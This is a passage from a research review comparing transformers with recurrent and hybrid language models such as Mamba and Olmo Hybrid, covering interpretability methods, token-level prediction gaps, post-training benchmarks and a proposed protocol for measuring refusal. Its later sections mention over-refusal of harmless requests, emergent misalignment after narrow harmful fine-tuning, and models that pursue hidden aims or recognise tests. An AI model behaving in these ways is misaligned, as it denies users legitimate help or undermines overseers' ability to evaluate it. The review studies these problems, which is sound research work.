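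*What replaces an attention pattern.* Earlier work by Ali and colleagues, which both Wang and Sen Sharma cite, found attention-like weights inside Mamba. For the simple Mamba-2 recurrence, they follow from writing out the sum in the state:

oₜ = Σᵢ≤ₜ wₜᵢ vᵢ

wₜᵢ = (αᵢ₊₁ αᵢ₊₂ ⋯ αₜ)(kᵢ · qₜ)

The weight wₜᵢ is the match between an earlier token's key and the current query, reduced by all the decay since that token. Unlike attention weights, these weights can be negative and need not add up to one. In the first version of Mamba, each channel has its own decay and so its own set of weights, which makes 1,536 sets per block in Mamba-130M.

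In Gated DeltaNet, later tokens can also overwrite what an earlier token stored:

wₜᵢ = βᵢ kᵢᵀ Mᵢ₊₁ Mᵢ₊₂ ⋯ Mₜ qₜ, where Mⱼ = αⱼ(I − βⱼ kⱼ kⱼᵀ)

A low weight can mean that the current query does not match the old key, that the memory has decayed, or that a later token has replaced it.

The short convolution makes these weights easy to misread. In Wang's experiment, the information about B entered the state one position late, so a map of the weights would point to the wrong token. The convolution also undermines attention knock-out, a method that blocks information from passing from one token to another. Setting wₜᵢ to zero removes what the layer wrote at position i, but the convolution has already copied some of that token's information into the next few positions.

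Sen Sharma and colleagues found no clean way to block a single connection between two tokens in Mamba, so they replaced a token's input to the convolution and recurrence with an average value. This stops the token's information from reaching any later token in those layers. Blocking the tokens that describe the relation lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50%, and blocking the subject did the most harm in the early layers and in layers 43 to 48. This pattern resembles the flow of information in transformers. But the method also changes every token between the subject and the last token, so it cannot show what information passes directly from one to the other.

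When comparing a recurrent model with a transformer, the residual stream is a better place to start intervening than the recurrent state, because both models have a residual stream. The state is useful for finding out what a recurrent model remembers, but it is much larger. In Mamba-130M, one block's state has 24,576 numbers, compared with 768 in a residual-stream vector. Researchers also need software that gives them access to the state's intermediate values, which fast implementations often do not return.

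The choice of replacement values also matters, because setting a component to zero can put the model in a condition that never occurs in normal use. Kale and colleagues avoided this by using only values that the same model had produced on a similar prompt. As a control, they also swapped the outputs of recurrent layers that seemed to contribute little. In Nemotron-H, these control swaps introduced the new name almost as well as swaps of the important layers did, but only swaps of the important layers removed the old name. Without the control, the ability to introduce the new name would have looked specific to the important layers.

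A method has more chances to succeed in a model where it can search more places. In the fact-editing study, three matrices in each of Mamba's 64 blocks gave 192 possible edits per fact, compared with 32 in Pythia. In a fair comparison, researchers would try a similar number of places in each model, choose the layer and matrix on one set of examples, and report results on another. For steering, they can test a range of strengths and compare the models at strengths that degrade their ordinary predictions equally. For sparse autoencoders, they should match the number of active features and the reconstruction quality, because the same sparsity penalty can have different effects on two models.

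### Results by method

| Method | What it uses | Models | Closeness of match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Layer outputs | Mamba-2.8B, BTLM-3B | Same corpus and chat data, similar size | Works on both; largest effects 0.15 and 0.20 |
| Steering | Layer outputs | RWKV-5 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat | Size only | RWKV weaker on some behaviours but steadier |
| Tuned lens | Layer outputs | Pythia, Mamba, RWKV-4 | Same corpus, different recipes | Works on all; higher perplexity for Mamba |
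| Probes for the correct answer | Layer outputs | Mamba-2.8B, BTLM-3B | Same corpus and fine-tuning tasks | 0.71–0.78 for Mamba, 0.66–0.75 for BTLM |
| Anomaly detection | Layer outputs | Mamba-2.8B, BTLM-3B | Same corpus and fine-tuning tasks | 0.76–0.82 for Mamba, 0.81–0.85 for BTLM |
| Sparse autoencoders | Layer outputs | Pythia-160M, Mamba-130M | Same corpus and token budget, different recipes | 0.681, against 0.725 between two Pythias |
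| Sparse autoencoders | Layer outputs | Pythia-160M, RWKV-169M | Same corpus, different token budgets and recipes | 0.61 from Pythia, 0.49 from RWKV |
| Activation patching | Layer outputs | Pythia-2.8B, Mamba-2.8B | Same corpus and token budget, different recipes | Same two locations, but component roles differ |
| Fact editing | Weight matrices | Pythia-2.8B, Mamba-2.8B | Same corpus and token budget, different recipes | Works on both; best on Mamba's output matrix |
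| State steering | Recurrent state | Mamba-2.8B, RWKV-5 7B | No transformer equivalent tested | Works, with a small gain over ordinary steering |
| Tracing the induction circuit | Recurrent state | Mamba-130M | Transformer circuit taken from earlier work | Similar steps, with information stored one token late |
| Copying recurrent layer outputs | Layer outputs | Qwen3.5, Granite 4.0 | No matched transformer | Recurrent layers determine what attention looks up |
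| Attention knock-out | Attention weights | Mamba-2.8B | Compared with earlier results on GPT models | Works only in part; cannot isolate one connection |

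## Comparing behaviour and the course of learning

Researchers can also compare architectures by giving two models the same text and comparing the probabilities they assign to each next token. This does not require matching an attention head or MLP in one model to a component in the other. On most text, matched models of different architectures make very similar predictions. The remaining differences are concentrated in particular kinds of token, so an average over a whole text can hide them.

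### The same phases of learning in three architectures

Michaelov and colleagues studied the course of learning with Parc, their suite of small Pythia, Mamba and RWKV-4 models. They added the Pythia family and the Stanford GPT-2 models, for a total of 1,418 checkpoints. They gave every checkpoint the same 77,999 sentence openings from the web and recorded the probability it assigned to the word that came next. None of these openings appeared in the models' training data.

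They then measured how far three simple properties of a word account for that probability. One is the word's frequency in the training corpus. Another is its 5-gram probability, which is how often it follows the previous four words in that corpus. If those five words never occur together, the estimate uses only the previous three words and multiplies the result by 0.4, and it keeps shortening the sequence in this way until it finds one that does occur. The last property is similarity to the context, the cosine between a vector for the word's meaning and the average vector of the words before it. For each checkpoint, they fitted a linear regression:

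ln p(w) ≈ a + b₁ ln p₁(w) + b₅ ln p₅(w) + c s(w)

Here p(w) is the model's probability for the word w, p₁ is the word's frequency, p₅ is its 5-gram probability and s is its similarity to the context. Each regression coefficient measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on one property when the other two are held fixed. R² is the share of the variance in ln p(w) that the three properties together explain.

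Every model went through the same three phases. At first, b₁ and c rose quickly, so the models favoured common words and words related to the context. Then b₁ fell and b₅ rose as the models learned which words follow which. Finally, the coefficients levelled off.

The three properties explain the most variance early in training, when frequency has its strongest influence and R² peaks at 0.86 to 0.98, depending on the model. At that point, the model has learned little beyond word frequencies. R² then drops sharply, though it stays above 0.5 even in the largest Pythia models. The three properties therefore leave up to half of the variance in a finished model unexplained, and any abilities that separate the architectures would probably be found in that unexplained part.

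The timing of the phases depends on more than architecture. Larger Pythia models generally reach each phase earlier than smaller ones, but the order is reversed for the two sizes of GPT-2. The models trained on OpenWebText also reach the phases in fewer steps than Pythia, even though their batches contain a quarter as many tokens. A difference in timing between an original Pythia and a Mamba from another project could therefore be unrelated to recurrence.

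Michaelov and colleagues also compared the Parc models' predictions directly. From step 80 onwards (about 42 million tokens, or 2% of the run), the log-probabilities of any two models correlate at 0.93 or more, whether the models are two seeds of one architecture or have different architectures.

### What a high correlation can hide

This agreement is weak evidence about rare tokens, partly because the test contains few of them. Every test word is a single token in all the models' vocabularies, which excludes many rare words because tokenizers usually split them into several pieces. The sentences have no capital letters after the first word, which excludes most names. The models were also given only the beginning of one sentence at a time, so no item tested recall of an earlier sentence.

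A correlation can also stay high when two models differ greatly on a few items. Suppose log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 3 nats (the unit of loss when it uses natural logarithms), and two models agree exactly except on a random 1% of words, where one model's log-probability is 2 nats lower. That model gives those words about a seventh of the probability that the other does, but the correlation would still be 0.998. If its log-probability were 2 nats lower on every word, the correlation would be exactly 1.

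The Parc results are good evidence that small models learn to predict ordinary words in the same order, whatever their architecture. Researchers have to look at the tokens that require recall or state tracking to find out whether the architectures differ in those abilities.

### Where Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid differ

Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, did this with Ai2's 7-billion-parameter pair. They ran both final models on the same passages of up to 8,192 tokens, including books, news, Wikipedia, scientific papers, Python, HTML and LaTeX. For each token xᵢ, they calculated the paired loss gap:

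Δᵢ = ln p_hybrid(xᵢ) − ln p_transformer(xᵢ)

Both probabilities are for the same token after the same preceding text. A positive gap means that the hybrid predicted the token better.

In prose, the average gap is 0.0384 nats for content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, and 0.0238 for function words, such as "the" and "of". Raising e to the power of the gap gives a probability ratio, which is about 1.039 for content words. The hybrid therefore gives the correct token 3.9% more probability than the transformer does, as a geometric average. If the transformer gives a noun a probability of 0.200, a typical hybrid probability would be 0.208. For function words, the advantage is 2.4%. These gains multiply over a text, so over 100 content-word tokens the hybrid would give the correct sequence about 47 times as much probability.

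Content words are also rarer and harder to predict than function words, which alone could explain the larger gap. Li and Merrill therefore used a regression to control for difficulty, word frequency, position and earlier occurrences of the same token, and the contrast between content and function words remained. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) adds that the hybrid's advantage is especially large for adverbs and adjectives. The hybrid also has a large advantage on one function word, the "there" in "there is".

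Li and Merrill give a mathematical reason why function words leave less room for improvement. Given the class of the next word, ignoring the rest of the context raises a model's loss by at most ln V nats on average, where V is the number of words in the class. This bound is correct but very loose. Even for a class of two words it is 0.69 nats, 29 times the measured gap for function words, so class size alone cannot explain the gap.

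The hybrid's advantage nearly disappears where the text repeats itself and a model can predict the next token by copying. Li and Merrill measured the gap on tokens that complete a repeated sequence of 1 to 16 tokens, and it approached zero as the sequence got longer. A ceiling effect could partly explain the narrowing, since two models that both assign the correct token a probability near 1 cannot differ much. But repetition also favours the transformer in the regression, which compares tokens of similar difficulty. The estimates for the longest sequences are uncertain because long repetitions are rare.

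Similarly, the hybrid's advantage is larger for opening brackets than for closing ones in all seven kinds of text. A closing bracket depends on an opening bracket already in the text, which attention can look up, whereas an opening bracket starts something new. Li and Merrill write in their conclusion that closing brackets favour the transformer, but their results on natural text support only the weaker claim that the hybrid's advantage is smaller for closing brackets.

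They then used three sets of artificial prompts to vary the distance between the relevant information and the prediction from 32 to 1,024 tokens.

| Probe | Prompt | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun memory | Two people of different genders and roles, then filler, then a mention of one role | "he" or "she" | Hybrid prefers the correct pronoun by a larger margin |
| Entity tracking | Two people of the same gender with different attributes, then filler, then a question about one attribute | The right name | Hybrid above chance at every distance; transformer below chance at intermediate distances |
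| Structural closure | An opening bracket or tag, then filler | The matching closing bracket or tag | Transformer has the lower loss at every distance |

Li and Merrill conclude that recurrent layers help when the model must maintain a description of a situation, and that attention is enough when the answer follows from a visible opening bracket. All three probes depend on earlier text, so distance alone does not determine which model does better.

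The entity-tracking result is weaker evidence about state tracking than its name suggests. The people's attributes never change, so the task is closer to recall, where attention should in theory have the advantage. There are also only two possible answers, so a score below chance means that the transformer systematically picks the wrong name. It may, for example, tend to pick the person mentioned last, and a different prompt might remove that bias. A version in which the attributes change several times would test state tracking more directly.

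### A closer match at 1 billion parameters

Li and Merrill attribute the token-level differences mainly to architecture because they consider the Olmo pair closely matched in data and recipe. But as discussed earlier, the released models differ in their pretraining mix, mid-training and treatment of long texts. A better data mix could easily help a model predict content words, which depend on knowledge of the subject. It less obviously explains the contrast between opening and closing brackets, which appears in prose, code and markup.

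Li and Merrill used three smaller models that provide a cleaner test. These are 1-billion-parameter checkpoints from Ai2's development runs, one a transformer, one a hybrid and one a pure Gated DeltaNet model, all trained on a matched data mix and token budget. Li and Merrill say the checkpoints were released under the Apache 2.0 licence. If so, other researchers can compare a recent recurrent model with a matched transformer, which the 7-billion-parameter pair does not allow.

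Averaged over all tokens, the transformer and the recurrent model have about the same loss late in training. On tokens that complete a repeated five-token sequence, the recurrent model's loss is 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher than that of both models with attention, which means those models give the repeated token a probability 11% to 22% higher. The recurrent model offsets this with lower loss on other tokens. If the repeated tokens made up a tenth of a text and the recurrent model were 0.15 nats worse on them, it would need to be only 0.017 nats better on the rest for the averages to be equal.

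Li and Merrill also scored a second group of tokens, from the ten kinds of content word that had most favoured the hybrid at 7 billion parameters, excluding any that completed a repetition. The hybrid does best on these tokens and the transformer worst, with a largest gap of about 0.12 nats, compared with 0.06 over all tokens. They chose these kinds of word using the 7-billion-parameter pair, so the result is partly independent confirmation that the hybrid is better on them.

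It is less clear that these tokens measure state tracking. Li and Merrill excluded tokens that complete repeated sequences of one to four tokens. A repeated sequence of one is any token that has occurred before, so, read literally, this rule leaves only tokens making their first appearance in the passage. If so, the hybrid's advantage on these tokens cannot come from tracking which of two people already mentioned has the book. It could come from representing the topic better, which also helps to predict new words.

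### Human reading, in-context learning and copying in the Pile models

Three studies from 2024 compared the behaviour of the older Pile-trained families. In *Revenge of the Fallen?*, Michaelov and colleagues tested how well 14 Pythia, Mamba and RWKV-4 models predict human responses to text. Six of their twelve datasets record the N400, a brain signal that researchers often use to measure how strongly a reader predicted a word. The other six record reading times. For each word, they calculated the model's surprisal, −ln p, and measured how much it helped predict the human response.

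At equal size, a recurrent model fit every N400 dataset best, but no difference between architectures on these datasets remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Part of the recurrent advantage came from better text prediction overall. On four of the six datasets, models that predict text better also predict the N400 better, and Mamba has lower perplexity than Pythia at each size. When Michaelov and colleagues compared models by perplexity instead of size, Mamba's advantage on those four datasets shrank.

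By contrast, Pythia predicted reading times on both eye-tracking datasets at least as well as the recurrent models at every size. On one of these datasets, Mamba and RWKV-4 remained significantly worse even after accounting for perplexity. Recall may play a part. The recurrent models tended to do better on the N400 datasets and one reading dataset, where the models received only the current sentence. Pythia tended to do better on four of the other five reading datasets, where the models received the whole passage up to that point. The two groups of datasets also differ in how researchers wrote the sentences and measured the responses, so context length is only one possible explanation. Overall, the differences between architectures were much smaller than the differences between models of the same architecture.

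*Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same model families can work out a task from five examples in the prompt. The 18 tasks include naming a country's capital, turning a plural into a singular and translating between English and French or Spanish. Mamba-2.8B did about as well overall as the Pythia models, and Mamba beat RWKV-4 at every comparable size. A fixed-size state therefore does not prevent this kind of learning, at least when the prompt is short.

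Grazzi and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to infer a linear function from example points. With up to 40 examples, the number used in training, Mamba and a transformer both came close to least squares, the standard statistical solution. With more than 40, all three Mamba runs became much worse, while two of the three transformer runs hardly changed. Grazzi and colleagues had removed the transformer's position encoding because it made longer inputs harder, so a standard transformer might do worse.

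The largest difference between these families is in copying, as Jelassi and colleagues found with the phone-book test. The results of the three studies are compatible because a recurrent state needs to hold little information for a few short examples or a single sentence, but many exact details for a long list of names and numbers, any of which might be needed later.

### What newer recurrent models have changed

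Unlike Mamba, some newer recurrent models can track state. Li and Merrill write that some of these now solve the standard test, a version of the shell game with five objects, almost perfectly. Because the test no longer separates the best recurrent designs, they propose tests in which the text keeps introducing new people or objects and changing the relations between them. These tests would also be closer to what ordinary text requires.

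The weakness in copying has lasted longer. The 1-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet model still has it, as did NVIDIA's Mamba-2 after 3.5 trillion tokens.

*MesaNet* (2025) introduces a newer recurrent design and compares it with other recurrent models and a transformer, each trained on 50 billion tokens. In one test, the models translated French, German and Romanian into English, with up to 50 examples in the prompt. MesaNet did best among the recurrent models in most settings, but all of them trailed the transformer by a wide margin, especially at 1 billion parameters.

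In the tests by Grazzi and colleagues, by contrast, Mamba-2.8B scored between 67% and 83% on four translation tasks and beat even Pythia-12B on each. Those tasks have short answers that are either right or wrong. Translating a whole sentence probably depends more on recall, because the model has to return repeatedly to the exact wording of the source. The models also differ in training data and budget, so a direct test would give one matched pair both short-answer and whole-sentence translation tasks.

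### Choosing test items

An average loss or benchmark score is enough to decide which model predicts text better overall, but to find out how architectures differ, researchers should report separate results for repeated sequences, content words new to the passage, and closing brackets. This requires no additional training, though Li and Merrill needed about 100 GPU-hours to score the 7-billion-parameter pair and 20 more for the smaller models. Researchers should choose the categories in advance or on a different pair of models, because in any large set of categories some will favour one model by chance.

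Pairs of prompts that differ in a single respect are more informative than a collection of unrelated tasks. One prompt might state that a key is in a drawer and ask for its location 500 tokens later. The other could be the same length but have the key move three times. A model that fails only on the second has trouble with updates, while a model that fails on both may have trouble with recall. Repeating the pair with different amounts of text before the question would show whether performance declines with distance. The names and locations should include rare words that span several tokens, which the Parc test leaves out.

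The smaller the expected difference, the more items a comparison needs. If the paired gap had a standard deviation of 1 nat from token to token, an average gap of 0.15 nats, like the one on repeated sequences, would exceed two standard errors after about 180 tokens. The function-word gap of 0.0238 nats would take about 7,000. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so a real test needs more than this, and they should come from many documents.

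Researchers who are testing an interpretability method need different items. If a recurrent model cannot retrieve a phone number, a probe that fails to find the number in its activations may be working correctly. Short prompts that both models answer correctly avoid this problem, and the tasks Grazzi and colleagues used are a good source of them.

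## Comparing post-training and safety behaviour

Much of the behaviour that alignment researchers study, such as refusing a harmful request, comes from post-training. To compare this behaviour across architectures, researchers need models that match in both pretraining and post-training.

The Pile families, Parc and NVIDIA's public models are almost all base models, so researchers can control every step of post-training. The models need not be large. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) measured differences in refusal in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia after short post-training. The 2.7-billion-parameter trio of Transformer++, Mamba-2 and a hybrid could probably support similar experiments, and it includes a purely recurrent model.

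According to Ai2's model card, both models in the Olmo pair have a post-trained version fine-tuned on reasoning, one fine-tuned on instructions and one trained further on preferences. Olmo 3 also has versions that went through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model writes its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. The hybrid has no RL versions, so its last version should be compared with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO rather than Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which had the extra RL stage.

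### How Ai2 post-trained the hybrid

Merrill and colleagues applied three stages of Olmo 3's recipe in sequence. In the first, the hybrid learned to imitate 2.9 million examples, mostly with long written reasoning. In the second, it learned from 2.2 million examples that answer without reasoning first. The third stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which used 260,000 prompts, each with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. In the length-normalised form that Ai2 used, the loss is

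loss = −ln σ(β [r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)])

r(y) = (1/|y|) ln(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x))

Here x is the prompt, |y| is the answer's length in tokens, p is the model's current probability for the answer, p₀ is its probability at the start of the stage, σ is the logistic function and β is 5. Training makes the preferred answer more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was at the start of the stage. Because the two Olmo models start the stage with different probabilities, the same pairs of answers can change them in different ways.

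The instruction and preference data were identical for both models. For the reasoning stage, Ai2 added examples of tool use to Olmo 3's data, which raised the total from 45.4 to 47.6 billion tokens. The later versions build on this stage, so a difference in tool use between any released versions of the two models could come from the added data. Merrill and colleagues published the modified dataset, so other researchers could retrain Olmo 3 on it.

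The hybrid's learning rate was 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ in both fine-tuning stages and 1 × 10⁻⁶ in DPO. Merrill and colleagues do not report a search for the best rate.

### Better knowledge and chat, worse mathematics

The table gives Olmo 3's score first, then Olmo Hybrid's.

| Test | After reasoning fine-tuning | After instruction fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.9 / 80.5 | 67.1 / 71.9 | 69.1 / 73.6 |
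| PopQA (facts) | 20.8 / 25.1 | 16.5 / 16.8 | 20.7 / 21.0 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 45.8 / 47.0 | 30.0 / 36.8 | 37.9 / 38.0 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 84.1 / 84.6 | 51.0 / 47.3 | 69.3 / 57.3 |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 57.9 / 55.1 | 18.0 / 17.0 | 28.4 / 29.1 |
| MATH | 94.4 / 93.8 | 65.1 / 66.7 | 79.6 / 72.9 |
| Omega (mathematics) | 37.8 / 35.1 | 14.4 / 16.0 | 22.8 / 19.5 |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 69.6 / 66.2 | 6.7 / 6.7 | 23.5 / 10.1 |
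| AIME 2025 | 57.6 / 55.2 | 7.2 / 8.8 | 20.4 / 10.2 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 88.2 / 86.3 | 69.8 / 69.2 | 72.9 / 75.1 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 63.2 / 63.7 | 56.5 / 55.3 | 55.9 / 56.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 / 65.5 | 20.0 / 21.3 | 18.8 / 22.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.9 / 80.4 | 81.7 / 81.5 | 82.0 / 80.5 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 30.0 / 31.6 | 27.4 / 29.0 | 29.3 / 33.3 |
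| AlpacaEval (chat) | 43.9 / 49.0 | 21.8 / 25.6 | 43.3 / 56.3 |

The hybrid leads on MMLU by 4.5 to 5.6 points after every stage, which fits its advantage on exam questions as a base model. After DPO it is also 13.0 points ahead on AlpacaEval, where a judge model rates answers to ordinary requests. But it is 12.0 points behind on BBH and 10.2 on AIME 2025.

Most of the hybrid's gap to Olmo 3 appears only in the last stage, DPO, although Merrill and colleagues summarise the losses as a weakness in extended reasoning. After reasoning fine-tuning, when the answers are longest, the hybrid trails Olmo 3 by only 2.4 points on AIME 2025 and is slightly ahead on BBH. After instruction fine-tuning, it is level or slightly ahead on all four mathematics tests. DPO then raises Olmo 3's AIME 2025 score by 13.2 points and the hybrid's by 1.4. On BBH, Olmo 3 gains 18.3 points and the hybrid 10.0, but on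 AlpacaEval the hybrid gains more, 30.7 points against 21.5.

The hybrid can solve many of these problems when it reasons at length, so losing information during a long solution is unlikely to be the cause. DPO may instead have taught the two models different styles of answer. If the hybrid learned to write shorter solutions, for example, it could score well with a judge but worse in mathematics. Comparing the lengths of the released models' answers would test this.

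The AIME scores are also imprecise. Each year's test has 30 problems, so a gap of 10.2 points is about three problems. The same pattern appears in both years and on BBH, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though Ai2 ran each stage only once.

### What could explain the losses

Ai2's main explanation is that the training data, much of it answers from stronger "teacher" models, suited Olmo 3 better than the hybrid. In Interconnects, Lambert calls the hybrid a "sufficiently different student model" that may need other teachers. This is plausible, but it has to explain why the hybrid did well with the reasoning data and fell behind only with the preference data.

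Merrill and colleagues also found that the hybrid's scores depend heavily on the settings of the software that generates its answers. Small numerical errors can build up in the recurrent state as an answer grows. But if these errors alone explained why the hybrid scores lower than the transformer, the gap should be largest on the longest answers, where the hybrid scores almost as well.

A third possible cause is that the base models had different data mixes and mid-training. Two more causes, which Ai2 does not propose, are worth testing. The hybrid may need a different learning rate in DPO, or its DPO code, which is separate from the software Ai2 used for fine-tuning, may have a fault.

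| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data suited to Olmo 3 | Train both models on pairs from several sources | The gap changes with the source |
| Errors while generating answers | Run the same models in slower, more precise code | The hybrid's scores rise and Olmo 3's do not |
| Base models' training data | Post-train Ai2's matched 1-billion-parameter models | The gap disappears |
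| Learning rate | Try the same range of rates on both models | The gap shrinks when each model has its best rate |
| Fault in the DPO code | Repeat the stage with an independent implementation | The hybrid's scores change |

Developing better data for the hybrid alone would improve the model but would not show that the old data caused the gap, because the same new data might help Olmo 3 just as much. The 1-billion-parameter models may score too low on AIME to show a difference, so easier mathematics questions would be a better test.

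### Safety comparisons across architectures

Merrill and colleagues did not test safety and list this as a limitation. No published study appears to compare refusal, harmful compliance, honesty or unwanted generalisation between a transformer and a matched recurrent or hybrid model after the same safety training. The closest matched study is by Paulo and colleagues, who steered Mamba and BTLM after identical chat training and probed versions fine-tuned to give false answers.

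*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) compares refusal across architectures, but its models are not matched. They are two transformers (Llama 3.1 and Mistral), Falcon Mamba, RWKV-6 and the hybrid Zamba2. Bosco and Srinivasan trained a probe to recognise harmful requests from a transformer's activations, then used a rotation to map between that model's activations and Falcon Mamba's. A rotation preserves distances and angles, so it cannot create a distinction that one of the models lacks.

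Bosco and Srinivasan kept the hardest type of request out of training. On those requests, the transferred probe reached an AUROC of 0.75, close to the 0.78 of a probe trained on Falcon Mamba itself. They also found related directions for refusal in the other models, with a weaker effect in RWKV-6.

These models differ in developer, training data and post-training, so the similar results suggest that safety probes can transfer. But the weaker effect in RWKV-6 could have many causes, and Bosco and Srinivasan tested only one version of that model.

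Recognising a harmful request is also different from refusing it. Bosco and Srinivasan detected harmful requests in five base Mamba models, which had no safety training, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99. A probe that transfers between architectures may therefore show only that both learn what harmful text looks like.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) separates recognizing harm from refusing in six models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Information about harm stays readable while the model reasons, but the signal that produces a refusal comes mainly from the MLPs as the answer begins. Qwen3.5 is a hybrid, though the study was not designed to compare architectures. If refusal works the same way in Olmo, replacing attention should have little effect on it, because the Olmo hybrid keeps its MLPs. Mamba has no separate MLPs, so a Mamba model might differ more.

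Another open question concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow subject makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads most closely associated with this behaviour in several fine-tuned models, and three of the top five locations were the same in every model. Only 8 of Olmo Hybrid's 32 layers have attention, so a matched study could test whether those layers or the recurrent layers play the same role.

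Any difference might also predate the fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could predict how it would score on particular alignment questions. Two base models with different training data could therefore respond differently to the same harmful examples, whatever their architecture.

The Pythia experiment in *Similar Models Learn Differently* shows that a small difference in earlier training data may affect how often a model refuses requests after post-training. The researchers took one checkpoint at about 50 billion tokens and trained one copy on 500 million tokens of web text and another on the same amount of safety-related text. Both copies then went through identical fine-tuning and DPO, with three seeds each. They wrongly refused harmless requests at nearly the same rate, 37.8%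 and 37.7%, but after DPO the copy trained on safety-related text had the higher overall refusal score.

That extra text was only about 1% of the model's training data. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid are known to differ in their data, so a difference in refusal between their released versions would be weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

### A protocol for comparing refusal in the Olmo pair

A manageable first study would ask whether a hybrid and a transformer learn to refuse equally well from the same examples.

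The last checkpoints from pretraining are a better starting point than the finished base models. Ai2's model card lists 6% instruction data in the hybrid's mid-training mix, or about 6 billion tokens per run. This is more than the 3.4 billion tokens in the instruction fine-tuning stage, so the finished base models have already learned a good deal about answering requests. Starting from the earlier checkpoints avoids this, although the pretraining mixes still differ.

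About 10,000 training examples should be enough for a first test. They would include refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to both ordinary requests and harmless ones that sound alarming. Both models should get the same examples in the same order and format. One teacher's answers may suit one model better than the other, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with answers from a second teacher.

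The researchers train each model at the same five learning rates, for example from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁵, doubling each time. They pick the rate with the lowest loss on ordinary answers kept out of training. They should not pick it by refusal score, which could reward a lucky run. If the best rate is at either end of the range, both models need a wider search.

Researchers should check that the two fine-tuned models follow ordinary instructions about equally well. They should also ask each model whether the test requests are harmful, because failing to recognise a harmful request is a gap in knowledge, which is a different problem from recognising the harm and answering anyway.

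*Safety measure.* Whole categories of harm should appear only in the test, since rewording a training example tests little more than memory. One useful score is

J = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on alarming but harmless requests

The score is the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses minus the percentage of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refuses everything therefore scores 0. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones scores 50, while one that refuses 75% and 10% scores 65. Both rates should appear beside the score, because users may care more about one kind of mistake than the other.

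The same judge should score both models' answers with the models' identities hidden, and people should check a sample from each. In the study by Bosco and Srinivasan, four automated judges agreed only 72.8% of the time, so the choice of judge could matter as much as the architecture.

Five fine-tuning runs per model, each with a different seed, are a reasonable minimum. If J has a standard deviation of 1.2 points between seeds, similar to that of wrongful refusals in the Pythia experiment, a difference between two models would need to be about 2.7 points to be significant at the 5% level with three runs per model, compared with 1.8 points with five. With 500 test requests, a refusal rate of 80% also has a standard error of 1.8 points from the choice of requests alone, and halving that takes 2,000 requests.

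To control for data, the researchers can run the same protocol on Olmo 3 from before and after mid-training. These two models have the same architecture, so any difference between them comes from training. If that difference is as large as the one between Olmo 3 and the hybrid, the main result is weak evidence about architecture. Repeating the experiment on the matched 1-billion-parameter models would be a stronger test.

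A final step could be to train both models on a harmless task, such as arithmetic, and measure refusal again. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, two versions of a model trained on a new task reached 40.0% and 39.8% accuracy, but one lost far more of its refusal behaviour.

Training for this study takes little compute. If each example has 500 tokens and the model goes through the data twice, one run takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At the efficiency implied by Allen-Zhu's figures, the twenty runs for the rate search and the seeds would take about 7 GPU-hours. Even if they took ten times as long, writing the test requests and checking the judge would probably still be more work than the training.

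### Alignment questions these suites cannot reach

Some alignment concerns involve models that can pursue a hidden aim over a long task or recognise when someone is testing them. If a study finds no such behaviour in models with 7 billion parameters, the models may simply not be capable enough. Researchers can still use the reasoning versions of the Olmo pair for simpler studies, such as checking whether the written reasoning mentions a hint that changed the answer.

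Long RL is impractical mainly because the hybrid has no RL version and making one would take a lot of compute. Merrill and colleagues estimate the compute needed to generate 1.7 million answers, enough for one RL run. With answers of up to 32,000 tokens and numerically stable settings, the hybrid would need about 59,000 GPU-hours and Olmo 3 about 74,000. The hybrid would still take longer, 920 hours against 769, because it would run on fewer GPUs. In Interconnects, Lambert writes that RL takes more compute for the hybrid, which does not fit these totals. At 4,000 tokens, the hybrid would need only about 1,300 GPU-hours, so short RL experiments are more realistic.

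Smaller hybrids further reduce the compute needed for these comparisons. In November 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presented five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Gated DeltaNet makes up 80% of their layers, and attention makes up the rest. According to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), applying RL directly to the largest base model raised its score on the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems from 37.4% to 77.3%.

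All five Olmicro models are hybrids, so the suite has no matched transformer. Ai2 also released shorter architecture experiments that allow comparisons under matched conditions. Because the training data and code are public, other researchers could train the missing transformer. Pretraining the smallest Olmicro takes about a day on eight B300 GPUs, or roughly 200 GPU-hours, and a transformer of that size should need a similar amount. The two models would share the same data at every stage and be small enough for a university group to run both safety training and short RL on them.

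Agentic behaviour, where a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, is harder to study with any of these models. Merrill and colleagues describe the lack of advanced tool use in Ai2's reasoning models as a known limitation. Only the hybrid had the additional tool-use examples. Researchers would first have to give both models the same tool training and show that both can complete ordinary tasks. Otherwise, a model might avoid a harmful action only because it cannot use the tools.

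## Checking whether a difference comes from the architecture

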